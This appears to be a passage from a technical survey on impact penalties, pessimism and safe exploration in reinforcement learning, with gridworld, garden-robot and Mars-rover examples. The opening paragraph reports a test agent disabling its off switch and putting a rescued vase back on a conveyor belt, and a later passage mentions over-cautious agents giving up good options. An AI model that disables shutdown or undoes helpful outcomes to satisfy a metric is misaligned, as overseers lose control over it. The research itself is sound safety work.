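The vase was on a conveyor belt and would break when it reached the end. The agent earned its reward by taking the vase off. The version of relative reachability in this test compared the world with one in which the agent had never acted, where the vase breaks. The agent was therefore still penalized after the rescue for the vase being intact, and it put the vase back on the belt. It disabled the off switch because the penalty covered only lost options, and staying switched on loses none.

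Attainable utility preservation compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, so it penalizes the agent for the rescue only once. It also penalizes gains in ability, including those from avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests with the same two changes. In a revised version of their paper, Krakovna and colleagues found that both measures did well on three gridworlds with this moment-by-moment comparison. The choice of baseline seems to have mattered more than which measure was used.

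These worlds were tiny, and Krakovna and colleagues chose k for each one by looking at the hidden score, which a real designer couldn't do. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high k and lowering it until the agent does its job. At any k above 1, their agent never reached the goal, because reaching it ended the round and all chance of auxiliary reward, so the agent would have received 1 − k, which is negative.

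The agent also has to know what its actions do before an impact penalty can discourage side effects. Turner and colleagues' agent learned its auxiliary values by acting at random for the first 4,000 of 6,000 rounds, during which nothing stopped it from wedging the box. They say their concern is the finished policy, and that designers should be able to add methods for safe exploration. An impact penalty can therefore protect the vase, which pessimism fails to do, but it doesn't keep the robot off ice it has yet to try.

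More recently, Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted attainable utility preservation to language-model agents. They name three weaknesses of the original: designers have to compute the auxiliary values, they have no principled way to choose k, and they get no guarantee about how often harm will occur. The new method replaces the auxiliary values with scores from any set of overseers, such as smaller models or estimates of uncertainty. An action costs more the further its scores are from those of a cautious default. The method also adjusts k after every step:

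$$k_{t+1}=k_t+\eta\,(\ell_t-\alpha)$$

Here ℓ is 1 if the action did harm and 0 if it didn't, α is the rate of harm the designers will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustments. With α = 5%, a harmful action raises k 19 times as much as a harmless one lowers it, so k holds steady when one action in twenty does harm.

Overman and Bayati report that on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based games that track unethical behaviour, their method substantially reduced violations, to rates close to the targets, while preserving reward. This is an improvement where harm is mild, fairly common and easy to notice, but the method is less useful against a catastrophe, because k rises only after something has gone wrong. But since estimates of uncertainty can serve as overseers, designers could use the method to penalise uncertainty and change at the same time.

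### Harm in familiar steps

An agent that relies on novelty to detect harm will miss harm that people do every day. If the gardener has always rinsed his brushes in the pond, a robot that learns from him will rinse them there too, and it won't treat the solvent as a danger because solvent goes into the pond every evening.

The flowers and the ice also differ once somebody has crossed them, because a crossing shows whether the ice will hold but not whether the flowers matter. Even so, the precedent theorem no longer protects the flowers after the mentor first crosses them. Cohen and Hutter's agent predicts the reward signal, which continues as before after the crossing.

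Inverse reward design doesn't have this problem, because it treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants. The robot stays uncertain about what she wants until somebody asks her. Considering hypotheses about her wishes as well as about the reward signal would therefore protect flowers for longer, but the robot would also avoid harmless shortcuts until she answered.

Ebtekar and Cohen's bound partly addresses harms that build up. It applies to each event separately, so it can cover the first dead fish, which is a new event even when it follows ten thousand familiar capfuls of solvent, provided that L is large enough for that event. But as with the heater and the curtain, the agent might hand over to a mentor just before the last capful, when the pond is already nearly dead.

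An agent that asks for help in unfamiliar situations could stop earlier if its description of the situation included the total amount of solvent in the pond, because it would ask once the total was well above any on record. But a designer who thought of tracking the total could probably have put it in the reward function too.

Impact penalties don't solve this either. If the agent compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, it measures tonight's damage against a pond that already contains last night's solvent. The penalty for the tenth vase was small for the same reason. A comparison with a world in which the agent had never acted would count the total damage, but that comparison also led the agent to put the rescued vase back on the belt.

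### Somebody has to try the ice

Pessimism can look like a way of avoiding exploration altogether, since the agents in the table mostly get new information from a mentor, a record or a person who answers questions. Ebtekar and Cohen accept this, saying that in fully general environments an agent can't guarantee safety on its own and needs some outside guidance. They add that, without further assumptions, an agent can't tell opportunities from dangers in an unknown environment.

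However, milder forms of caution allow experiments. Suppose the robot will run its errand 100 times. The path is worth 5 points per trip, and the shortcut is worth 8 if the ice is sound. There is a 5% chance that the ice will be too thin all winter. The robot can first put one wheel on the ice at the edge, where the water is shallow. If the ice holds there, it is safe everywhere. If it breaks, the robot loses one point and uses the path from then on.

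| Plan | Ice is sound | Ice is thin | Average of worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the path | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Test the edge first | 800 | 499 | 649.5 |

A maximin robot skips the test, which would take one point off its score, because in the worst world the result would not change what it does. A robot that uses conditional value at risk (CVaR) over the worst tenth of cases runs the test, and would do so for any share above about 5%. It still refuses to drive straight across if falling into the pond is bad enough.

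The objection holds for strict pessimism but not for risk aversion in general. The milder rule makes exploration safer here because the robot has a test that it already knows is low-risk. Moldovan and Abbeel's novice helicopter pilot, who at first stays just above the ground, relies on similar knowledge. The robot has no such test for the flower bed, so it has to ask.

### When doing nothing is dangerous

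Every approach in the table has a fallback that someone had to supply. The worst-case rule can't supply one by itself, as the reference-point problem in Lavaland showed. If the fallback is harmful, an agent will reliably do harm when it is very unsure, because that is when it uses the fallback.

Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road. If the agent does nothing, the car crashes and any coffee in it spills, so an agent that compares its actions with doing nothing is not penalized for spilling the coffee.

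Attainable utility preservation would be worse in this case. A crash destroys the agent's ability to earn nearly any auxiliary reward, so steering round the bend preserves far more of that ability than doing nothing. The penalty counts gains as well as losses, so it would be large for staying on the road. The same feature made the agent leave the off switch alone. In both cases, doing nothing ends the agent's activity, and the formula doesn't distinguish a wanted shutdown from an unwanted crash.

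A bad baseline can create harm that wouldn't have happened otherwise. In another of Krakovna and colleagues' gridworlds, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer, and the agent can reach its goal equally fast whether or not it touches the dish. Without a penalty, the agent usually left the dish alone. With a penalty for departures from the starting state, measured by either relative reachability or attainable utility, it took the sushi off the belt, because the dish can't be restored once the customer has eaten it.

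Designers can respond by choosing a competent fallback. For the car, this could be a policy that follows the road, although Krakovna and colleagues say it is hard to define such a default that works for all tasks. Overman and Bayati let the default vary with the situation. For instance, it could be the action with the least known harm or the one on which the overseers' scores vary least. They prove that a high enough k makes their agent choose the default every time, so their guarantee requires the default to be safe.

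A mentor is a more flexible fallback, but may need time to understand the situation. A household robot can usually wait, but a car that hands over control halfway round a bend can't, so its designers have to provide a policy that can start driving immediately. Pessimism is therefore easier to justify for work that can be interrupted safely.

### Where the two problems overlap

The common rule can prevent harm that comes from ignorance, as long as the agent can represent what it doesn't know. The agent needs a hypothesis under which the action turns out badly, must give it enough weight to affect the decision, and must have a tolerable alternative to the action.

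Unsafe exploration is by definition harm from ignorance, so pessimism and risk aversion cover most of what an agent has to avoid. The main gap is a danger that none of the agent's hypotheses includes, such as thin ice for a robot that has only modelled solid ground. Safe exploration also requires the agent to learn whether the ice is safe, which takes a low-risk test, a record or a mentor.

Only some side effects involve ignorance. Examples are a robot driving into lava that its designer never saw, or breaking a vase when nobody has broken one before. More caution about the unknown can't prevent a side effect when the robot knows it will break the vase and none of its candidate reward functions treats that as mattering. To prevent these side effects, designers need an impact penalty, a better reward function or a mentor who looks after vases.

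## What conservatism costs in capability

An agent that guards against the unknown always gives something up, but the price takes different forms. There are four main costs:

- The agent misses good options, such as the pot of gold. The Lavaland robot loses most this way, as do language-model agents that stop when they already have everything they need.
- The agent takes up a mentor's time. This is the main cost of asking for help in unfamiliar situations, and of the long rollouts in Golden Handcuffs.
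- The agent stays near the level of its mentor or its record. This limits imitators and offline learners most.
- The agent needs more computation. Nobody can run the two Bayesian agents in full, and several reward models need much more memory than one.

Designers can often trade one drawback for another. SafeCommit, for example, gave up far fewer tasks once it could run a few checks first. But some loss is unavoidable, because an agent that avoids every unknown danger can't be sure of finding the best policy.

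### An agent that has to try everything

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen and colleagues examine asymptotically optimal agents. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every environment that a computer can simulate, the value of its policy is certain to approach the best value achievable from its current situation. A weaker version requires this only on average over time. Both requirements are modest because they set no deadline and ignore opportunities the agent has already lost. Even a robot at the bottom of the pond meets them if it can do no better from there.

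Cohen and colleagues prove that such an agent will nevertheless end up destroyed or incapacitated. They show that for any event E, with probability 1, either E happens or it becomes inaccessible. Inaccessible roughly means that the agent never again gets a recognisable opportunity to cause E with even a small fixed probability. They call an agent incapacitated if its own destruction has become inaccessible. For example, a robot that can't get to a pond, a road or a staircase avoids the dangers of all three, but it can do little useful work.

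The theorem assumes that the agent can't rule out any computable environment in advance. It also assumes that the true environment contains no heaven, meaning no course of action that leads to nearly perfect rewards from then on. For the asymptotically optimal agents that researchers had already designed, the result holds even without the second assumption.

The theorem can be proved by contradiction. Suppose a robot passes the pond every day, has driven onto the ice nine times, and never does so again. Suppose also that a second world behaves exactly like the true one until the robot's tenth trip onto the ice, after which every reward is perfect forever. Because the robot never makes that trip, it sees and does the same things in both worlds. In the second world, it therefore passes up perfect rewards every day, and its policy never approaches the best achievable value. An asymptotically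 optimal agent has to succeed in that world too, so it must make the tenth trip and, by the same argument, every trip after that.

The argument applies to any fixed-length plan that a computer could carry out, starting from any recognisable situation that keeps recurring. If each attempt has at least a 1% chance of wrecking the robot, the robot has at most a 37% chance of surviving 100 attempts and at most about a 1 in 23,000 chance of surviving 1,000.

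In μ_E, the world used in Cohen and Hutter's safety proof, reward stops after a new event, whereas in the imaginary world it becomes perfect. An agent cannot be both sufficiently pessimistic and asymptotically optimal, because sufficient pessimism makes it avoid the event in case reward stops, while asymptotic optimality requires it to cause the event in case reward becomes perfect.

Cohen and colleagues mention that one of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it very unlikely and, unlike an asymptotically optimal agent, never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing out.

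An ordinary Bayesian agent can also stop exploring. In one example, a safe action always gives a reward of 1/2, and another action gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent initially thinks there is an even chance that this step will never come. At the beginning, the second action is worth trying. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, it puts the chance that the action will ever give a reward below 1%. Another try is then worth at most about 0.46, compared with 0.5 for the safe action, so the agent gives up and never finds out whether the rewards would have started at step 101.

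The theorem shows that a cautious agent must give up a guarantee, but it doesn't show how much reward the agent will lose. If the true world contains no heaven, a robot doesn't miss one by staying off the ice, although it may miss a useful short cut. The result also matters less to designers who know enough to rule out most of the alternative worlds.

### Settling for a mentor's level

Cohen and colleagues propose a weaker goal, which is that an agent should eventually do at least as well as a mentor while deferring to the mentor less and less. Their agent, Mentee, achieves this. It maximises expected reward and leaves all exploration to the mentor. The more it expects to learn from watching the mentor, the more likely it is to hand over control. It has only a finite amount to learn, so its probability of handing over falls to zero.

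This makes Mentee's exploration as safe as the mentor, but the agent can still cause a disaster when acting on its own beliefs if those beliefs generalise badly. Cohen and Hutter designed their pessimistic agent to guard against that as well.

Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on a ten-by-ten grid. Some cells dispensed rewards, and others held traps that gave −30 at every step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. On average over 20 runs, Mentee did better than its mentor and better than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor on only 6.7% of steps. It therefore took little of the mentor's time and was held back little by the limits of his ability, but the grid was small and Mentee's hypotheses about it were well chosen.

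### When the worst case is all that counts

The pessimistic agents described so far ignore possibilities that are too improbable, or at least give them less weight. Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a stricter rule. It changes Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience, so that the estimates describe the worst case instead of the average. After the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, it updates its estimate as follows:

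$$\hat Q(s,a)\leftarrow\min\Big(\hat Q(s,a),\ r+\gamma\max_{a'}\hat Q(s',a')\Big)$$

The estimates have to start high, because they can only fall.

Worst-case caution sometimes lowers the average return only slightly. García and Fernández reproduce an example of Heger's with two policies. Apart from a small term common to both, one policy returns 311 on average but only 44 in the worst case, while the other always returns 310. Choosing the second policy, as the worst-case rule requires, lowers the average by 1 and raises the worst case by 266.

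The rule loses much more reward when the worst case is rare and harmless. Suppose a shortcut is worth 10 points, but one time in a thousand a gate is shut and the trip is worth nothing. The familiar path is always worth 1 point. Once the robot finds the gate shut, its estimate for the shortcut falls to zero and never recovers. It takes the familiar path from then on and loses about 9 points per trip on average. The robot has a 63% chance of finding the gate shut within its first thousand trips.

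As the robot gathers more data, it becomes more pessimistic, because Heger's estimate approaches the worst possible result. A lower confidence bound would instead approach the true average.

Gaskett (2003) tested worst-case Q-learning in a simulated world with a cliff, where chance affected outcomes and the agent always chose the action it rated highest. García and Fernández report that the method showed "extreme pessimism", and Cohen and Hutter cite his finding that such pessimism did more harm than good. This is probably because, when any move can go wrong, a worst-case agent rates each route as if every move will. A route far from the cliff can then end in a fall just as a route along the edge can, so the agent has no reason to prefer the safer route.

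*Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* similarly describes the worst-case criterion as "typically too restrictive".

Gaskett also tested a milder rule. The agent assumes that at each future step it will take the worst available action with probability q, and the best one otherwise. The value of arriving in state s′ is then

$$(1-q)\max_{a'}Q(s',a')+q\min_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

Suppose the best next action is worth 10 both at the edge of the cliff and a few cells inland. The worst next action at the edge, stepping over, is worth −100, while the worst inland is worth 8. If the worst action gets weight q = 0.05 and the best gets the rest, the edge is worth 4.5 and inland 9.9, so the agent stays inland unless the edge route offers an advantage of more than about 5 points. With q = 0.01, the difference is only about 1 point. The agent therefore avoids places where a single mistake would be very harmful,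 but it doesn't treat every route as hopeless.

### Pessimistic about danger, optimistic about reward

Gaskett's rule still uses one number for both danger and disappointment. Suppose the garden robot finds a third path on solid ground. Nothing there can hurt the robot or anything else, but the path may be overgrown, so it could be worth anything from 3 to 8. A maximin robot compares the worst case of 3 with the 5 it gets from the familiar path, and never tries the new one.

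A robot that estimates danger and reward separately can be cautious about danger and optimistic about reward. It tries the third path because the path is safe and might be worth 8 points. If the path is worth only 3, the robot loses 2 points once, but if it is worth 8, the robot gains 3 points on every later trip.

The harder task is to find out what is safe without doing anything dangerous. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, developed a method for this called SafeMDP. The agent knows where each move would take it but not which places are safe. A place is safe if some measurable quantity, such as the thickness of the ice, is at least h. The agent works as follows:

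1. It starts in a set of places that the designers know to be safe.
2. It takes a measurement and updates a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate m(s) and a standard deviation σ(s) for every place s. From these it calculates a lower confidence bound, m(s) − kσ(s), and an upper one, m(s) + kσ(s).
3. It looks for new places near those it already considers safe. If the quantity changes by at most L per unit of distance, a place at distance d from a safe one must be safe too, as long as the lower bound at the safe place minus L × d is at least h.
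4. It adds a new place only if it can get there from the current set and return to it without crossing unsafe ground.
5. It picks its next measurement optimistically. It considers the places in its set where a result as high as the upper bound would show that somewhere new is safe, and goes to the one it is least sure about.

The agent repeats this until no such place remains, or until it has measured the remaining ones accurately enough.

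Suppose the pond has five cells in a row, and the robot needs ice at least 5 centimetres thick. The thickness changes by at most 2 centimetres between neighbouring cells. The robot starts on cell 2, which its owner has checked. Cell 1 lies below a small step, so the robot could drop to it but couldn't climb back. A single reading is accurate to within 0.5 centimetres, and taking n readings divides this margin by the square root of n.

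| Cell measured | Readings there | Thickness in cm | What the robot can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 7.5 to 8.5 | Cells 1 and 3 have at least 5.5 cm. It adds cell 3, but not cell 1, because it couldn't return. |
| 3 | 1 | 6.7 to 7.7 | Cell 4 has at least 4.7 cm, which isn't enough. Better readings might change that. |
| 3 | 7 | 7.01 to 7.39 | Cell 4 has at least 5.01 cm, so the robot adds it. |
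| 4 | 1 | 5.5 to 6.5 | Cell 5 has at least 3.5 cm. Even if cell 4 had 6.5 cm, cell 5 might have only 4.5, so the robot stops. |

The robot takes nine readings to gain two cells, and it never stands on ice that it hasn't already shown to be thick enough. The drawback of this caution is that cell 5 may be solid too, but the robot can't find out from cell 4 without taking a risk.

Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent never enters an unsafe place and eventually explores everything it can show to be safe and reachable, up to a chosen accuracy. Their method also takes less computation than Moldovan and Abbeel's, which solves a large optimisation problem at every step.

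"Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes" tested its SafeMDP algorithm on a 120 by 70 metre map of real Martian terrain, using a simulated rover that could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees. In 525 rounds, the rover explored over 80% of the area it could safely reach. The paper also tested the algorithm with parts removed. Without the return check, the rover soon got stuck. Without the safety threshold, it crossed the rim of a crater and attempted an unsafe move. Without the optimistic choice of measurements, it stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area.

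The rover was much less cautious than the theorem requires. For a failure probability of δ, the theorem sets the multiple k at round t by

$$k^2=2B+300\,I_t\,\ln^3(t/\delta)$$

where B limits how irregular the terrain can be and I is the most information that t measurements could provide. At round 525 with δ = 0.05, this makes k about 490, even if B is zero and I is only 1. A standard deviation of one millimetre in the height difference between two neighbouring cells would then become a margin of 49 centimetres. The rover was allowed to climb only 47 centimetres from one cell to the next, so it could hardly have moved.

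Turchetta and colleagues instead used a k of about 1.4, aiming for safety in each round separately rather than over the whole run. If the model's probabilities are right, a move that only just passes the test has about an 8% chance of breaking the limit. The rover had some further protection because they had set the limit at 25 degrees instead of 30. The value of k covered by the proof is very far from a useful one, as is also true of Cohen and Hutter's β.

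The method also needs a safety signal that the robot can measure and that changes gradually from place to place. The ice has such a signal, but the flowers don't, because no sensor can measure whether the designer cares about them and the boundary between lawn and flower bed is sharp. This way of reducing the capability lost to caution therefore helps much more with unsafe exploration than with side effects.

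Designers can also make the agent's mistakes survivable. Cohen and colleagues compare this with parenting. Parents try to arrange a child's surroundings so that she might break an arm but not her neck. By the time she is on her own, she should know enough to tell which unknown things are too dangerous to investigate.

### Setting the level of caution

Each of these methods has a number that controls how cautious the agent is, and a small change in it can reverse a decision. In the two-path example, if the robot subtracts k standard deviations from the mean, the unfamiliar path scores about 5.4 at k = 0.2 and 4.8 at k = 0.3. The familiar path scores 5, so the robot switches to it once k passes about 0.26. For any k above that, the robot gives up the same 1.6 points per trip on average.

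The value of k at which the choice flips depends heavily on the task:

| Unfamiliar path | Mean | Standard deviation | Robot refuses if k is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, or −20 with a 5% chance | 6.6 | 6.1 | 0.26 |
| 10, or −20 with a 5% chance | 8.5 | 6.5 | 0.54 |
| 8, or −40 with a 5% chance | 5.6 | 10.5 | 0.06 |
| 8, or −20 with a 1% chance | 7.7 | 2.8 | 0.98 |

A robot with k = 0.4 would refuse the original short cut but accept the same 5% risk of disaster if success were worth 10 instead of 8, which few people who chose that k would have in mind.

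A limit on the probability of disaster is easier to understand. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (Geibel and Wysotzki, 2005) defines risk as the probability that a policy will lead to an error state (one that is undesirable or dangerous). The agent looks for a good policy among those whose risk is below a "user-specified threshold". With a limit of 4%, the robot rejects every short cut in the table except the last, however much success is worth.

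However, the designer has to list the error states, and won't include a crushed flower bed if they never thought of flowers. A single limit also treats all errors as equally bad, whether a disaster subtracts 20 points or 40.

Some methods adjust the level of pessimism automatically. *Learning Pessimism for Reinforcement Learning* describes an agent that learns how large its penalty should be while it learns the values of its actions. In *A Case for Validation Buffer in Pessimistic Actor-Critic*, Nauman, Ostaszewski and Cygan (2024) adjust pessimism throughout training using a small validation buffer, a store of experience for checking the agent's estimates.

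Both methods use pessimism to correct errors in the agent's estimates, such as ordinary Q-learning's tendency to rate actions too highly. This avoids some needless caution. But even a robot with perfectly accurate estimates would take the unfamiliar path if it cared only about average reward, because that path averages 6.6 and the alternative averages 5. Accurate estimates don't determine how much reward the robot should give up to avoid a small chance of disaster.

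Trials are a poor guide to how cautious a robot should be when disasters are rare. Suppose a designer tests different levels of caution in 20 gardens, each with a 5% chance of thin ice. There is a 36% chance that none of the gardens has any, in which case a robot with no caution earns a reward of 8 in every garden and a cautious one earns 5, so the trials favour no caution. A cautious robot gives up some reward in every trial but benefits only when something would otherwise have gone wrong. Designers therefore need to decide in advance how bad a rare disaster would be and how much reward they would give up to avoid it.

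Geibel and Wysotzki let the user set the limit on risk. This is reasonable if the robot works in the user's own garden, since the same person gains the time and may lose the flowers. In a public park, the user would gain the time but other people might lose the flowers, so the user would probably allow too much risk. The park's managers could instead set a maximum risk, which users could lower but not raise.
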